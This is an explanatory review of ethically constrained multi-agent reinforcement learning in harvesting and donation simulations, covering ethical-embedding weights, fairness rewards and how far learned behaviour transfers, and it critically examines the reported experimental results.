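# Ethically constrained reinforcement learning in shared-resource simulations, and how far the learned behaviour transfers

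## Shared-resource simulations and how agents learn in them

Ethically constrained reinforcement learning trains software agents by trial and error, with an added requirement to respect the interests of others. Much of the research uses simulations of a shared resource. In a typical simulation, several agents harvest a resource that regrows only if they leave some of it, and whatever one agent takes is no longer available to others who may need it more.

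In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed work published up to the start of that year and found very few test cases that more than one team had used. The exception was fair sharing of resources among several agents, where the usual measure was whether the community could support all its members.

### Reinforcement learning

The agent in such a simulation is a program that controls one gardener. At each time step, the environment has a state (the positions of the plants and gardeners), the agent takes an action such as moving or picking, and it receives a reward, a number set by a rule the designers wrote. Picking an apple might give a reward of 1 and every other action 0. The agent tries actions without being told which is right, and the learning algorithm makes those that led to more reward more likely. Training produces a policy, a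 rule for choosing an action from what the agent observes. An episode is one run of the simulation from a fresh start to its end, often 1,000 steps, and training usually takes thousands of episodes.

The agent maximises a sum of rewards over time, rather than just its next reward. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes this in the standard form as the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. An apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now if γ = 0.99, but less than 0.00003 if γ = 0.9. An agent that discounts as steeply as the second has almost no reason to leave a plant standing, even if it has the garden to itself.

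In a small world, the algorithm can keep a table with an estimate of future reward for every state and action. A map with dozens of apples and several gardeners has too many states for a table, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network. In deep Q-learning, the network estimates the future reward of each action. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), used in most recent harvesting studies, adjusts the policy itself and uses an estimate of future reward to judge whether an action turned out better than expected.

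### Several learners at once

A Markov game extends the model to several agents. They all act on the same state, their combined actions and usually chance determine the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. In many harvesting games an agent sees only a window around itself, which makes the game partially observable.

When agents share an environment, how well one agent's policy performs depends on what the others do. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) set out the standard terms in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*. If all the other agents held their policies fixed, the remaining agent would face an ordinary single-agent problem, and the policy that solved it would be its best response. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent can gain by changing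 only its own. During training, however, all the agents learn at the same time, so an action that earned a high reward earlier may earn a low one later.

A social dilemma arises because a Nash equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) classify policies as cooperating or defecting and set three conditions for a social dilemma: the group's total reward rises whenever one agent switches from defecting to cooperating, each agent faces at least one situation in which defecting gives it a higher reward, and all agents prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. An earlier definition in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two motives for defecting: greed, where defecting is more rewarding because many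 others cooperate, and fear, where it is more rewarding because few do.

Researchers have to check whether a given game meets the definition, usually with a Schelling diagram, which plots the average reward of cooperators and of defectors against the number of agents cooperating. Willis and colleagues tested a mushroom-picking game that looked like a dilemma and found that it was not one. Red mushrooms reward only the eater and green ones reward everybody, but eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so a purely self-interested agent does better in the long run by eating green. An agent that appears to cooperate in a game like this may therefore be acting only in its own interest.

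### Taking less and giving more

A common-pool resource, such as a stock of fish or regrowing apples, is hard to keep people from using, and each unit taken leaves less for the rest. *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (2025) recounts the classic dispute about such resources. Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that individual incentives lead to overuse that harms everyone involved, the "tragedy of the commons". Elinor Ostrom replied, drawing on field studies, that local governance and mutual restraint often prevent it. With a public good, the danger is instead that nobody will contribute to it. In Clean Up, a standard test game, apples grow only while somebody cleans a polluted river, but agents get no reward for cleaning.

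For ethical purposes, the distinction between restraint (not over-harvesting) and beneficence (giving something to others) matters at least as much. Many studies test only one of them. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) includes a test of restraint alone, a survival game in which every unit of wood beyond eight per episode counts as a violation. The agent harvests alone, so the limit represents other people's interests even though no other harvester is present to benefit. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues study beneficence in an apple-gathering game where agents with unequal abilities can put apples into a donation box or take them out.

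The simulated garden most like a real allotment also tests whether agents give to each other. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024) assign each of four agents a plot in a community garden. The plots differ in how many berries they grow, and an agent can throw berries to a neighbour whose plot is poor. But a new berry appears whenever an agent eats one, so the agents can't deplete the garden and never have to limit what they eat. Learning to share there is weak evidence about whether they would show restraint with a resource that could run out.

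### What self-interested learners do

The baseline for all this work is *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, a 2017 DeepMind study by Perolat, Leibo and colleagues that used no ethical reward. It placed deep Q-learning agents in an orchard, where each learned only from the apples it collected itself. An agent could move, turn, stand still, or fire a beam that removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 steps. Firing earned no reward, and being hit carried no penalty beyond the lost time. Agents could not give each other apples, so the game tests restraint but not beneficence.

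The regrowth rule creates the dilemma. In Perolat and colleagues' simulation, the chance that a picked apple returns at a given step depends on how many apples remain within two squares of the spot: 0.1 with more than four, 0.05 with three or four, 0.01 with one or two, and 0 with none. An apple therefore takes about 10 steps on average to return in a dense patch and 100 in a thin one. A bare patch stays bare until the episode ends.

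Since the reward of any one agent says little about the state of the group, the study introduced four measures that later work has largely kept:

- Efficiency is the total reward of all agents, divided by the length of the episode.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. With N agents whose returns (total rewards) are R₁ to R_N, it equals 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ). If four gardeners pick ten apples each, equality is 1. If one picks all forty, it is 0.25, the lowest value possible for four.
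- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A low figure means that they ate early and found nothing later.
- Peace is the average number of agents not sitting out a time-out.

Equality is 1 even when every agent gets the same tiny harvest, and efficiency can be high when some agents get nothing. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, therefore also report the return of the worst-off agent and the Nash welfare, a kind of geometric mean of the agents' returns that falls steeply if any of them gets close to nothing. (It is unrelated to the Nash equilibrium.) In their Clean Up experiments, the most productive learners gathered 1,530 apples among five agents, an average of roughly 300 each, but the poorest agent earned nothing and the Nash welfare was 70.

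In the 2017 orchard, an agent on its own learned to harvest sustainably. Groups went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes the agents were clumsy, apples stayed plentiful, and the total harvest was close to its eventual peak. The agents found no use for the beam and stopped firing it. Then they became so good at picking that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level.

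When apples were scarce, the agents learned that hitting a rival with the beam left more for themselves. They kept doing it even when apples were fairly abundant, which put so many agents in time-out at any moment that the stock could recover. When Perolat and colleagues removed the beam, sustainability at the end of training was considerably lower. Efficiency and sustainability had both improved, though no agent had acquired any regard for another. A healthy stock at the end of an episode is therefore compatible with either concern for others or constant fighting that keeps the number of pickers down.

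In further experiments on exclusion, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent learned to drive the others out of a small territory and harvest sustainably inside it, and it earned more than they did. The other eleven generally depleted the rest of the map. Economists would predict roughly this, since an owner who alone profits from tomorrow's apples has a reason to leave some today. When all the agents had beams, harvests were unequal on maps with single-entrance regions, which were easy to defend, but not on maps with several entrances or no walls. The first agent to learn to guard a region eventually lost its lead on one walled map, but kept it on another where one region was richer than the rest.

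A Schelling diagram of the trained agents showed why the fighting persisted. After 3,000 episodes, an agent did better by using the beam than by not using it, whatever the others did, so every agent fired in the Nash equilibrium. The group would have collected the most if seven agents had not fired.

Learning algorithms have improved a great deal since 2017, but self-interested agents still mostly fail in shared-resource games. Hughes and colleagues found that a different self-interested learner failed in both an apple orchard and a river-cleaning game. In the open orchard of *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), seven PPO agents that each learned from their own apples reached a total return of 67, against 420 when all seven shared one common reward. They left on average fewer than one apple on the map, against about 24 with the shared reward. In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues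 reported that plain PPO agents rarely cleaned the river in Clean Up and never learned to accept a small loss by pulling a lever that would let others escape a room.

Small groups can avoid this failure. In a simulated orchard with the same basic dilemma, Willis and colleagues added self-interested agents one at a time and found that groups of two to four kept the harvest going, while the harvest collapsed in groups of five to seven. An agent that picks an apple gets all of it but bears only a share of the lost regrowth, and that share shrinks as the group grows. Some of what looks like greed in these simulations is bad coordination. Even with rewards fully pooled, seven agents collected less than one agent working alone, and would have done better if one had harvested while the other six stayed in a corner. A study that credits an ethical reward with reducing greed therefore needs to rule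 out better coordination as the cause.

### Adding an ethical requirement

Designers who want to improve on the baseline have three main options. The most common is to change the reward. Vishwanath and colleagues listed 22 studies that modified the reward function and only three that used constrained or "safe" reinforcement learning.

An agent's individual reward measures how well it does its own task. Designers add an ethical reward based on how the agent affects others, such as a bonus for a donation or a penalty for stripping a patch. They multiply the ethical reward by a number, called the ethical weight, before adding it to the individual reward.

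A constraint sets a limit on violations, such as an average of one per episode, and the agent pursues its individual reward within that limit. In the version Singh and colleagues trained, the algorithm raises the penalty for a violation while the agent is over the limit and lowers it while the agent is under.

A lexicographic priority ranks the ethical objective above individual reward, so individual reward counts only when choosing among options that are equally good ethically. Singh and colleagues use a softened form in which an episode's individual reward counts almost fully while violations stay within a set budget and hardly at all once they exceed it.

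### Acquisition and transfer

Whichever option the designers choose, they can ask about acquisition and transfer. Acquisition is whether the agents, in the simulation where they were trained, learn to act with regard for others when their individual reward alone would have led them to act differently. Transfer is whether they still act that way when conditions differ from training, such as with an unfamiliar partner, a scarcer crop or a setting outside the simulation.

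Researchers can use training curves and the measures above to answer the question of acquisition, but these provide very little evidence about transfer, because the agents in a training run have usually adapted to one another over thousands of episodes. Guo and colleagues mixed cooperative agents from one training run with self-interested agents from another. In the open orchard, a single defector severely cut the others' returns by picking the apples they had learned to leave on the trees. Mohamed and colleagues also point out that many methods for producing cooperation let each agent read the other agents' rewards directly, but that signal is rarely available outside a simulation.

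## A mathematical guarantee and its test in an apple-gathering game

A designer who adds an ethical reward has to choose its weight. Agents ignore the ethical reward whenever it conflicts with their own task if the weight is too low, and may neglect the task if it is too high. Designers usually tune the weight by hand, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, some weight makes ethical conduct the best policy for every agent, and they gave a procedure for computing the smallest such weight. They call the procedure ethical embedding because it embeds the ethical reward in the single reward from which the agents learn.

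The procedure changes only the rewards. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that designers can't choose every agent's learning algorithm or force an agent to put ethics first. But designers can give ethical conduct the highest reward, so that any agent good enough at maximising its reward ends up behaving ethically.

### Ethical policies and best-ethical equilibria

Each agent has an individual reward, R₀, and an ethical reward, Rₑ, which is the sum of two parts. The normative part is zero or negative and penalises breaches of a moral requirement, such as taking donations when wealthy. The evaluative part is zero or positive and rewards praiseworthy acts, such as rescuing someone from drowning. An action receives the same ethical reward whoever performs it, and no action receives both a penalty and a reward.

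A policy is ethical if it maximises the expected total on both parts at once, given what the other agents do. An agent therefore can't make up for a breach with good deeds elsewhere. A best-ethical policy earns the most individual reward among the ethical policies, so ethics has lexicographic priority over individual reward. The group is in a best-ethical equilibrium when every agent's policy is best-ethical given the policies of the others.

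The standard is so demanding that a policy that collects 95% of the available ethical reward does not count as ethical. Rodríguez Soto (2023) defends this in his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, by arguing that if some good deeds are optional, designers should leave them out of the ethical reward. He adds that a more relaxed definition would be worth studying.

### Why a large enough weight exists

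The agents learn from the combined reward R₀ + w·Rₑ, where R₀ is the individual reward, Rₑ is the ethical reward and w is the ethical weight. Suppose all agents but one keep their policies fixed, and the remaining agent can follow either an ethical or an unethical policy. The unethical policy may earn more individual reward over an episode, say 10 more, but it earns less ethical reward, say 4 less. The ethical policy earns more combined reward if 4w is greater than 10, so any weight above 2.5 is enough. In general, the weight has to exceed the unethical policy's gain in individual reward divided by its loss in ethical reward.

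In an environment with finitely many states and actions, an agent has finitely many deterministic policies (those that always choose the same action in the same state). There is therefore a highest weight needed to beat any one of the rival policies, and any weight above that is enough to beat them all. With infinitely many rivals, their ethical shortfalls might shrink towards zero while their individual gains did not, and then no finite weight would be enough.

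Singh and colleagues point out that weighted sums can't produce every possible compromise between two objectives. In a finite environment, though, weighted sums can always produce the policy that maximises one objective first, which is all the proof requires.

With several learners, the gain and the shortfall both depend on what the others do. The theorem therefore needs a stronger condition, that each agent has a best-ethical policy that is dominant, meaning it remains best whatever the others do. If every agent has one, there is a weight at which these policies are also dominant under the combined reward. They then form a Nash equilibrium, and each agent can learn its own policy without predicting what the others will do.

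A further theorem shows that the scale of the ethical reward doesn't affect the agents' incentives. If designers triple the reward for a donation, the procedure finds a different weight that keeps those incentives the same. The relative size of penalties and rewards doesn't matter either, because an ethical policy must do as well as possible on both.

### What the proof assumes

The environment must be finite, and the agents must be able to observe its full state. Ethical conduct must also be possible, meaning that a single policy can avoid as many penalties and earn as many rewards as any other. Rodríguez Soto links this condition to the philosophical principle that "ought implies can". The condition excludes moral conflicts, in which an agent can do one good thing only by doing something wrong.

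An independent test came close to such a conflict. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, applied the single-agent version of ethical embedding to a robot delivering a package across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the river and need rescuing, but the robot may knock somebody else off the bridge if it hurries to help. In her simulation, the agent learned to avoid the conflict by waiting one step for the person on the bridge to move on, and it still reached the drowning person in time. Over 1,000 test episodes, it made 874 rescues and pushed nobody into the water. If the wait had been fatal, no policy could have done best on both parts of the ethical reward, and the theorem wouldn't have applied.

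The last assumption is that the agents will find the best policies, since the theorem only establishes which policies those are. Some algorithms that keep a table of values, such as Q-learning, provably converge to the best policy for a single agent in a fixed environment, but no deep reinforcement learning algorithm has that guarantee. Rodríguez Soto concludes that designers who use neural networks to compute the weight can't be sure it is high enough, and that even with a correct weight, an agent that learns with a neural network may never reach the ethical policy.

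### Computing the smallest weight

The designer first works out the policies that the agents ought to learn. A dominant policy is best whatever the other agents do, so the designer can fix the others at any behaviour, such as standing still, and solve for one agent at a time. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues did this with an algorithm that gives the ethical reward lexicographic priority.

For each agent in turn, the designer then fixes the other agents at their ethical policies and calculates the lowest weight at which the agent's own ethical policy beats every alternative. The designer gives every agent the highest of these weights. Using a different weight for each agent would also work, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues thought it unfair to reward some agents more than others for the same good deed. They look for the lowest sufficient weight because too high a weight could make the agents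 disregard their own task.

This calculation tests each agent only alongside others that already behave ethically, so it also requires that an agent needs the strongest incentive in that situation. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have in mind duties that a few agents can fulfil for everyone, such as saving a child from drowning in a pond when several people are passing and one rescuer is enough. If the condition fails, a sufficient weight still exists, but the procedure may return one that is too low.

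The required weight also depends on which situations the designer includes. In Dargasz's simulation, a weight of 0.53 was enough if every episode began from the same starting position. When she required ethical conduct from every possible state, the weight needed rose to 3.56. The hardest state was one in which the robot was about to complete its delivery and had to turn back to save someone. A weight calculated from a typical start may therefore be far too low for an agent in an unusual position.

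### The Ethical Gathering Game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the procedure in a game they adapted from an earlier apple-gathering simulation. Two agents move around a four-by-three grid in which three cells grow apples. An agent picks an apple by stepping onto its cell, and each agent needs ten apples to survive. When both step onto the same apple, the more efficient agent always gets it. Either agent can put an apple into a shared donation box or take one out.

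For the individual reward, an agent gains 1 for each apple it gathers, loses 1 for each step it spends with fewer than ten apples, and loses 1 for each apple it donates. For the ethical reward, it loses 1 if it tries to take from the box when it has ten or more apples, and gains 0.7 if it donates an apple when it has more than ten and the box isn't full.

When both agents have apples to spare, the box is partly full and no apples are within reach, donating gives a reward of 0.7w − 1, taking from the box gives −w and doing anything else gives 0. Donating is therefore the best immediate choice only if the weight w is above about 1.43. These rewards are the same whatever the other agent does, as dominance requires.

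The computed weights were higher because the calculation also includes later rewards. An agent that stops to donate may, for example, put off picking an apple. With a five-apple box, the less efficient agent needed a weight of 2.6 and the more efficient one 1.6, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used 2.6 for both. At that weight, a donation brings an immediate net reward of 0.82. They repeated the calculation for boxes holding one and fifteen apples, and got weights of 2.2 and 1.9. The weight rises and then falls as the box gets bigger, so a designer couldn't have guessed it from the box's size.

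Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue informally that the game meets the theorem's conditions. They say the same simple policy is best for each agent, which is to gather apples until it has enough, then donate any surplus while there is room in the box, and keep what it gathers once the box is full. This argument is convincing when no apples are near, but less so when both agents can reach the same apples. The less efficient agent loses every contest, so its best route and the number of apples it will later have to give away both depend on which apple the other agent is heading for. Even on this tiny map, there may be no policy that is best against every possible opponent. The researchers acknowledge that testing whether a game has dominant equilibria is an open problem.

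### Results with two agents

Each agent learned independently by Q-learning over 60,000 episodes of 1,500 steps. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues then ran each trained pair 50 times for 400 steps, long enough on average for at least 20 apples to grow, which is the number the two agents need in total. For comparison, they trained another pair on individual reward alone. The table gives average holdings at the end of a run. The Gini index is rescaled so that it reaches 1 when one agent has everything.

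| Training | Ethical weight | Apples, less efficient agent | Apples, more efficient agent | Apples left in box | Runs in which both survive | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward only | none | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Box holds 1 | 2.2 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box holds 5 | 2.6 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box holds 15 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

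Agents trained on individual reward alone never used the box, and the less efficient one starved in 60% of runs. With the ethical reward, the more efficient agent secured its own ten apples and then began to donate, and the other took apples from the box until it had enough. In one run with the largest box, the less efficient agent also donated once its own survival was secure. The total number of apples gathered, including those in the box, stayed between 41 and 44 in all four cases, so the improvement came from sharing.

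The fall in the Gini index overstates the improvement, because the less efficient agent ended up with fewer apples when the box was larger, 12.4 against 15.5. Inequality fell because the more efficient agent put its surplus into a box that took longer to fill, and nearly 15 apples were still in it at the end. Both agents had enough by then, and the rules penalised them for taking more.

The apples go unused because the reward depends on the donor's own stock and on whether the box has room, but not on whether any agent needs apples. To keep the table of values small, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues gave each agent a simplified view of the game, with 18,432 states instead of the more than five million in a full description. An agent could see where the other was, how full the box was and roughly how many apples it had itself, but not how many the other had. The agents learned a rule that reliably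 helps a poorer neighbour in this game, even though they couldn't tell that the neighbour was poor.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also tried keeping the two rewards separate and using an algorithm that ranks them. When the agents ranked the ethical reward first, both always survived, though the more efficient agent had about five fewer apples at the end than under the combined reward. When they ranked the individual reward first, only the more efficient agent survived. This supports the case for changing the environment, because a separate ethical reward may have no effect if agents can choose their own priorities.

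### Five agents and partial observation

The exact procedure is impractical in much larger games because it has to work through every state. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) replaces its main steps with neural-network approximations. This version of the game has five agents, each of which sees only part of its surroundings, on a map with more than 10⁶⁴ possible states. The box holds 15 apples, and an agent needs 40 to survive a season of 500 steps. Efficient agents pick an apple successfully 85% of the time, and inefficient ones 15%. There are two populations, one with two efficient agents and the other with four.

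Mayoral-Macau and colleagues first trained a reference policy, using a new multi-agent version of PPO that gives the ethical reward priority. They then used binary search to find the lowest weight that would lead ordinary learners to do about as well ethically. They started with a range from 0, which is certainly too low, to 10, which they judged high enough. At each step, they trained agents with the weight in the middle of the range and compared the group's total ethical reward with that of the reference policy. If the two totals were within 4 of each other, the weight became the new top of the range. Otherwise it became the new bottom. The search stopped when the range was narrower than 0.2.

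For the mostly inefficient population, weights of 5 and 2.5 passed, and then 1.25, 1.875, 2.1875 and 2.34375 all failed, so the search settled on 2.5. For the mostly efficient population, it settled on about 1.72. Each search took six full training runs, on top of the one for the reference policy. Weights of 5 or more reduced individual reward and added very little ethical reward, which supports looking for the lowest weight that works.

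Mayoral-Macau and colleagues then trained new agents at the chosen weights, with each agent learning independently. In the mostly inefficient population, all five agents survived in 100% of episodes, compared with 10% for agents trained without an ethical reward. In the mostly efficient population, the figures were 98% and 66%. The second comparison is the easier test because the whole group survived without help in about two-thirds of episodes, even though the designers had meant inefficient agents to depend on it.

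The survival rates don't show how much worse the weakest agent fared in the mostly efficient population. The one inefficient agent had an average individual return of −18.1, compared with −7.9 under the reference policy. The four efficient agents averaged 19.9, slightly above their 18.8 under the reference policy. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues found that the efficient agents had learned to gather apples faster, which left fewer for the others. Since an agent loses a point for every step it spends below the survival threshold, the inefficient agent probably went hungry for much longer before it was safe. In the mostly inefficient population, the gap was small, −9.8 against −7.8.

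The test used in the search can't detect this kind of harm because it adds up the ethical rewards of all five agents and ignores their individual rewards. In the mostly efficient population, the total ethical reward under the final policies differs by only about 0.2 from the reference total of about 29. The tolerance is also generous. A group that earned 14% less than the reference would still pass, although under the original definition a policy that falls short by even 5% isn't ethical.

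A companion study with different settings shows more directly how the weight is calculated. In *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) trained five agents once with no ethical reward and once with an ethical reward weighted by 10. Without the ethical reward, one of the two efficient agents had an individual return of −125.3 and an ethical return of −0.3. With it, the returns were −164.7 and 15.3. Ethical conduct thus lowered the agent's individual return by 39.3 points and raised its ethical return by 15.6. The gain offsets the loss at a weight of 39.3 / 15.6, or about 2.5, and no other agent needed a higher weight. Adding a small margin gave a weight of 2.6.

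When the agents trained again with an ethical weight of 2.6, all of them survived in every test episode, whereas without the ethical reward they never all survived. The same efficient agent had an individual return of −138.0 and donated about as much as before, so the lower weight achieved the same result with a smaller loss to the donor. The inefficient agents needed no extra incentive, since their individual returns rose steeply once the others started to donate.

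These are good experimental results, but the theorem no longer guarantees them. In the companion study, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that full observation and dominant policies are unlikely in large, realistic environments, and that using neural networks means losing the guarantee of convergence. Without the theorem, the method for finding a weight is supported only by its success in three five-agent versions of one game.

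### What the designer still has to get right

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that agents will maximise the ethical reward they are given. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that this reward is correct. They warn that agents would also maximise a mistaken or malicious one, and recommend that an ethics expert oversee any real application.

Details of the simulation that seem unrelated to ethics can also change what the agents learn. In one version of Dargasz's simulation, the episode ended as soon as the robot delivered its package. An agent trained by ethical embedding and placed right next to its destination walked around it, most likely because a delivery would have ended the episode before it could carry out the rescue. In the same version, the person in the water was in no danger of drowning, but the robot went straight to them even though a slightly longer route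 would have let it deliver the package on the way. Dargasz doubts that ethics requires this, since the small delay would probably have been permissible, but an agent that must earn the most ethical reward possible cannot accept that delay.

The weight is specific to the environment for which the designer computed it. Dargasz points out that each change to her simulation, such as moving the place where people fall in, meant recalculating the weight and retraining the agent from scratch. The apple game needed a new weight even when only the size of the box or the mix of agents changed, so a guarantee for one set of conditions doesn't transfer to another.

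The game tests only beneficence, not restraint, because the agents can't exhaust the supply of apples. In the two-agent version, a cell with no apple or agent on it has a 5% chance of producing a new apple at every step, however many the agents have taken. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues describe depletion as a different problem, one that requires agents to coordinate.

Ethical embedding could in principle include a rule of restraint, such as a penalty for picking the last apple in a patch. An agent could avoid the penalty by never picking that apple, whatever the other agents did. But the best way to harvest within the rule would depend on how many apples the others left, and the theorem requires a policy that is best regardless of what they do.

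## Harvesting experiments with rewards for fairness and concern for others

In the donation-box game, agents earned the ethical reward for giving away a surplus, whether or not anybody needed it. Other designers base the reward on how well other agents are doing. They usually set its size by hand or by trial and error, so the evidence for their methods comes from experiments rather than a theorem.

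### A maximin reward in a community garden

Woodgate and colleagues tested the RAWL·E agent design in their community garden. It applies the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which is to make the worst-off individual as well off as possible. The researchers wanted a principle that doesn't depend on how the agents already behave, because agents that learn norms by copying each other can copy unfair ones.

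Four agents share a grid that starts with 12 berries. In the allotment scenario, each agent can harvest only its own plot. In the capabilities harvest scenario, the agents roam freely, but tall agents see only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. An agent can move, eat a berry or throw one to another agent, and it picks up any berry it can harvest where it stands. It loses a little health at every step and dies if its health reaches zero. An episode lasts 50 steps, or fewer if all four agents die sooner. Each agent learns from its own reward using deep Q-learning.

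An agent's well-being is the number of steps it could survive on its current health and the berries in its bag. Eating a berry leaves well-being unchanged, because carried and eaten berries count equally. Finding a berry raises well-being, and throwing one lowers the giver's well-being and raises the receiver's. The lowest well-being in the group therefore rises only when the worst-off agent finds a berry or another agent throws it one.

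A RAWL·E agent receives an ethical reward of 0.4 when its action raises the lowest well-being in the group, and −0.4 when it could have done so but acted differently. Woodgate and colleagues call this a self-directed sanction because it affects only the agent that generates it. They liken the positive reward to happiness at helping and the negative one to guilt. They compared RAWL·E agents with baseline agents without this reward. The table gives the rewards for both.

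| Event | Baseline | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Survive the episode | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Eat a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Forage where there is a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Throw a berry to another agent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try to eat without a berry | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Try to throw without a berry | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Try to throw with too little health | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Try to throw with nobody to receive it | −0.2 | −0.1 |
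| Die | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Raise the lowest well-being | 0 | 0.4 |
| Make no difference to the lowest well-being | 0 | 0 |
| Fail to raise the lowest well-being when able to | 0 | −0.4 |

These rewards reverse the agent's immediate preference between eating and sharing. A baseline agent gets 1.0 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing it. If throwing the berry would raise the lowest well-being, a RAWL·E agent gets 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for throwing it and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for eating it. Without the 0.4 sanction, eating would still earn more (0.8 versus 0.5).

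Each agent also has a module that records norms. The module stores what the agent does as if–then rules, such as "if my health is high and my neighbour's well-being is low, throw a berry". It scores each rule by how often the agent used it and how much reward followed, with older rules counting for less. From time to time it deletes the lowest-scoring rules. A rule becomes a norm when at least 90% of the agents have it, which in a group of four means all of them. In the published algorithm, the agent chooses its action before this module runs, and the stored norms do not affect later choices. The norms describe what the agents have learned, and nobody enforces them.

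RAWL·E agents used norms for throwing berries more often than the baseline agents did, averaging 42 times compared with 26 in the allotments scenario. Their norms were also more general. For example, one norm from the capabilities scenario was to throw berries when in high health, regardless of the neighbour's state. This resembles how the donation-box agents gave whenever they had a surplus.

### Results in the allotments

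Woodgate and colleagues ran each group for 2,000 test episodes in each scenario. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Allotment, baseline | Allotment, RAWL·E | Capabilities, baseline | Capabilities, RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | 5.81 | 7.69 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | 35.25 | 37.05 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 | 3.62 | 3.98 |
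| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | 16.52 | 16.96 |
| Episode length, in steps | 47.36 | 48.19 | 38.07 | 40.50 |

In the allotments, inequality of well-being halved and the worst-off agent's well-being rose by about 50%. The other three agents don't seem to have lost well-being as a group. Subtracting the lowest well-being from the total gives them an average of 16.3, compared with 14.8 in the baseline. The agent with the richest plot may still have lost some.

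Total well-being rose by 16% from a baseline of 51.50, the figure in Woodgate and colleagues' table. In their text, they mistakenly give the baseline as 20.60, which is the total of berries eaten by RAWL·E agents and would make the increase almost threefold. The effect size they report for total well-being, 0.64, matches the figure in the table.

The results are weaker for the amount of food eaten. In the allotments, neither the total eaten nor the amount eaten by the hungriest agent differed significantly between the two groups. Well-being includes berries that an agent is carrying, so some of the worst-off agent's gain may be food that it received but never ate. The increase in episode length was statistically significant but negligible by Woodgate and colleagues' standard. It also has little to do with the poorest agent, since an episode continues as long as any agent is alive.

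It is hard to credit the sanction with all of the improvement because RAWL·E and baseline agents also had different rewards for the same actions. Woodgate and colleagues cut the RAWL·E agents' rewards for foraging and eating from 1.0 to 0.8 and halved their penalties for failed attempts, so that these agents wouldn't win simply by receiving more reward. But these changes also make sharing more attractive. Even before the sanction applies, the reward for eating exceeds the reward for throwing by only 0.3 for a RAWL·E agent, compared with 0.5 for a baseline agent, and the penalty for a failed throw is half as large. A third group with the reduced rewards and penalties but no sanction would have separated the two effects.

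The baseline agents also earned 0.5 for every throw, so they were not purely self-interested either. This makes RAWL·E's advantage more impressive, because it came on top of an existing incentive to share. It also means the experiment doesn't measure how far either group had moved from self-interest.

The method as implemented also differs from the method as described. The published algorithm penalises the agent when the lowest well-being falls, while the version used in the experiments penalises it for failing to help when it could have. Because health declines at every step, the published rule could penalise an agent merely because time had passed. The experimental rule requires checking whether another action would have helped, which is easy for a simulator but much harder for an agent acting on what it can see.

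The listed settings can't all be right. An agent that starts with 5.0 health and loses 0.01 per step could live for 500 steps without eating, yet some groups died out within 50. Woodgate and colleagues report that RAWL·E did better in every setup they tried, including groups of two and different numbers of berries, so the direction of the result may not depend on the error. They have published their code, so it should be possible to check.

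They don't state how many times they trained each group. If the 2,000 episodes all came from one training run, they would show that those agents behaved consistently, but not that another run would produce similar agents.

Woodgate and colleagues also don't state whether they trained new agents for each scenario. An agent's inputs are its own health and berries, the distance to the nearest berry and every agent's well-being, so they could have used the same network in both. Unless they moved trained agents from one scenario to the other, the improvement in both is evidence only that agents can learn the behaviour separately in each. They make no claim about transfer.

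### Averaging several moral principles

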